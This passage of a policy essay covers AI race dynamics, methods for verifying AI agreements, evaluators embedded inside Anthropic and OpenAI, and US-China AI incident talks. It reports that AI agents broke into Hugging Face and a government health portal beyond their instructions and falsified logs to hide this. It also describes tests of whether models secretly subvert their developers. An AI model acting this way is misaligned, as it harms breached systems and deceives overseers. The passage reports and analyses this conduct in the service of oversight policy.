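The reply is more convincing about missed projects than about false alarms. Suppose that one large project in 100 is a real bid for dominance, and that a spy service spots every such bid but also misjudges 5% of ordinary projects. About five in every six alarms would then be false. As in the earlier deterrence game, ignoring the alarms would invite a bid, but acting on them would mostly mean attacking projects that posed no such threat. Fear of being too late would also push a state to act before checking.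 Data centres are exposed targets, so the situation has some of the danger of missiles in open silos.

A red line that everyone can recognise also fails to solve the problem if states approach it gradually. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), partly because AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He sees AI systems increasingly helping to build their successors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A rival watching AI's share of that work rise month by month would have no obvious moment to intervene, as with the gradual claims that tripwires are supposed to stop.

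The proposal is also in tension with the race models. Sabotage threats work better when states can see each other's progress, but close competitors can then also see how close they are.

### What outsiders can check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues conclude that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check each other's compliance with rules on AI. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. The methods are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips, and much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheats.

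If verification methods failed independently, six that each detected only a third of violations would together detect 91%. But a state with a secret stock of chips could evade all the chip-based methods at once.

Such methods could show how much computing power a project used and perhaps what kind of work the chips did. They would be much less useful for detecting a new algorithm tested on a small scale. They could not reveal what a government plans to do with a system or establish that the system is safe, which even its developer may not know.

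Inspectors inside a company can see more. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access so they can check whether it follows its stated practices. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and their governments would seek wider agreement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised the same access. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent outside assessment.

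Anthropic began giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

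Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see that material and publish their evidence and conclusions. This comes close to the approach the race models support, since it reveals safety effort while keeping some details of capability from competitors.

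OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

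| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about subversion by models |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff, with a process for requesting others |
| Publication | No prior approval needed, limited redactions | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence |

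OpenAI is not allowed to request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

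These limits matter most for what rivals can infer. If an assessor with full access finds nothing wrong, that is fairly strong evidence that the company is careful. But if the company chose the questions, the models and most of the witnesses, a careless company might have produced the same result, so the finding is closer to an assurance that any company could give. Apollo's right to say which questions it could not assess helps, because readers can at least see where the gaps are.

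Financial ties between assessors and developers can also weaken the evidence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic is paying for an assessment by the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant commercial ties to the companies they examine.

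All of this covers only American companies that have agreed to it. Chinese developers and the Chinese government have no inspectors of their own inside Anthropic, and METR's presence there gives American companies no information about a laboratory in Beijing.

### Washington and Beijing

Amodei attached conditions to his proposal to slow down. He argued that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and backed restrictions on advanced chips and the machines that make them. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

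In the notation of the game, an American company offered D and a newspaper close to the Chinese government saw H. The newspaper may not have misperceived the offer, because the plan had elements of both actions. It called for American companies to restrain themselves, but it was also meant to hold China back. The British fleet before 1914 raised the same difficulty. Better observation would not remove the disagreement, because Beijing could understand the chip restrictions accurately and still object to them.

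Donald Trump rejected the slowdown for a different reason. According to Alberto, he said, "Whoever wins AI wins." This is a belief that the race is highly decisive. When a race is highly decisive in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states take the most risks and publicity about capabilities is most likely to do harm. Even if the belief is wrong, it can produce a race, because each side's choices depend on what it thinks a lead is worth.

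In September, the United States and China nevertheless announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text uses "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

The incident channel addresses a real gap. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who observed that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the breach was not a deliberate attack.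 An agent that exceeds its instructions resembles the junior Athenian commander in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, except that a government may not know the agent came from its own side, while the commander's leaders would have known he was theirs.

A message alone would not be enough, since an attacker would also claim an accident. In the running example, at an error rate of 5%, one alarm raises suspicion to 69%. Suppose the accused state must send evidence, such as the agent's records, and a peaceful state can always do so. Suspicion then falls to 1/3 or less only if a real attacker could fake that evidence no more than about 22% of the time. This limit may be hard to meet. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to conceal what they were doing by falsifying logs.

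The channel would also need rules for when to use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that both countries would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

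US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November talks that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would help each side judge its own systems, even if the two do not trust each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in an American lead made him more willing to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations saw the lead as a difficulty because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which is the more worrying of the two views under the race models.

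Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first reports dealt mainly with trade and chips, so it is unclear how far the planned exchange on AI safety got. Three days earlier, the United States had announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* relays American reports that Trump had put off tougher limits, and quotes him as saying he did not want to insult China just before his visit. Washington may therefore have considered its policy that week restrained, while Beijing may have seen only the new rules.
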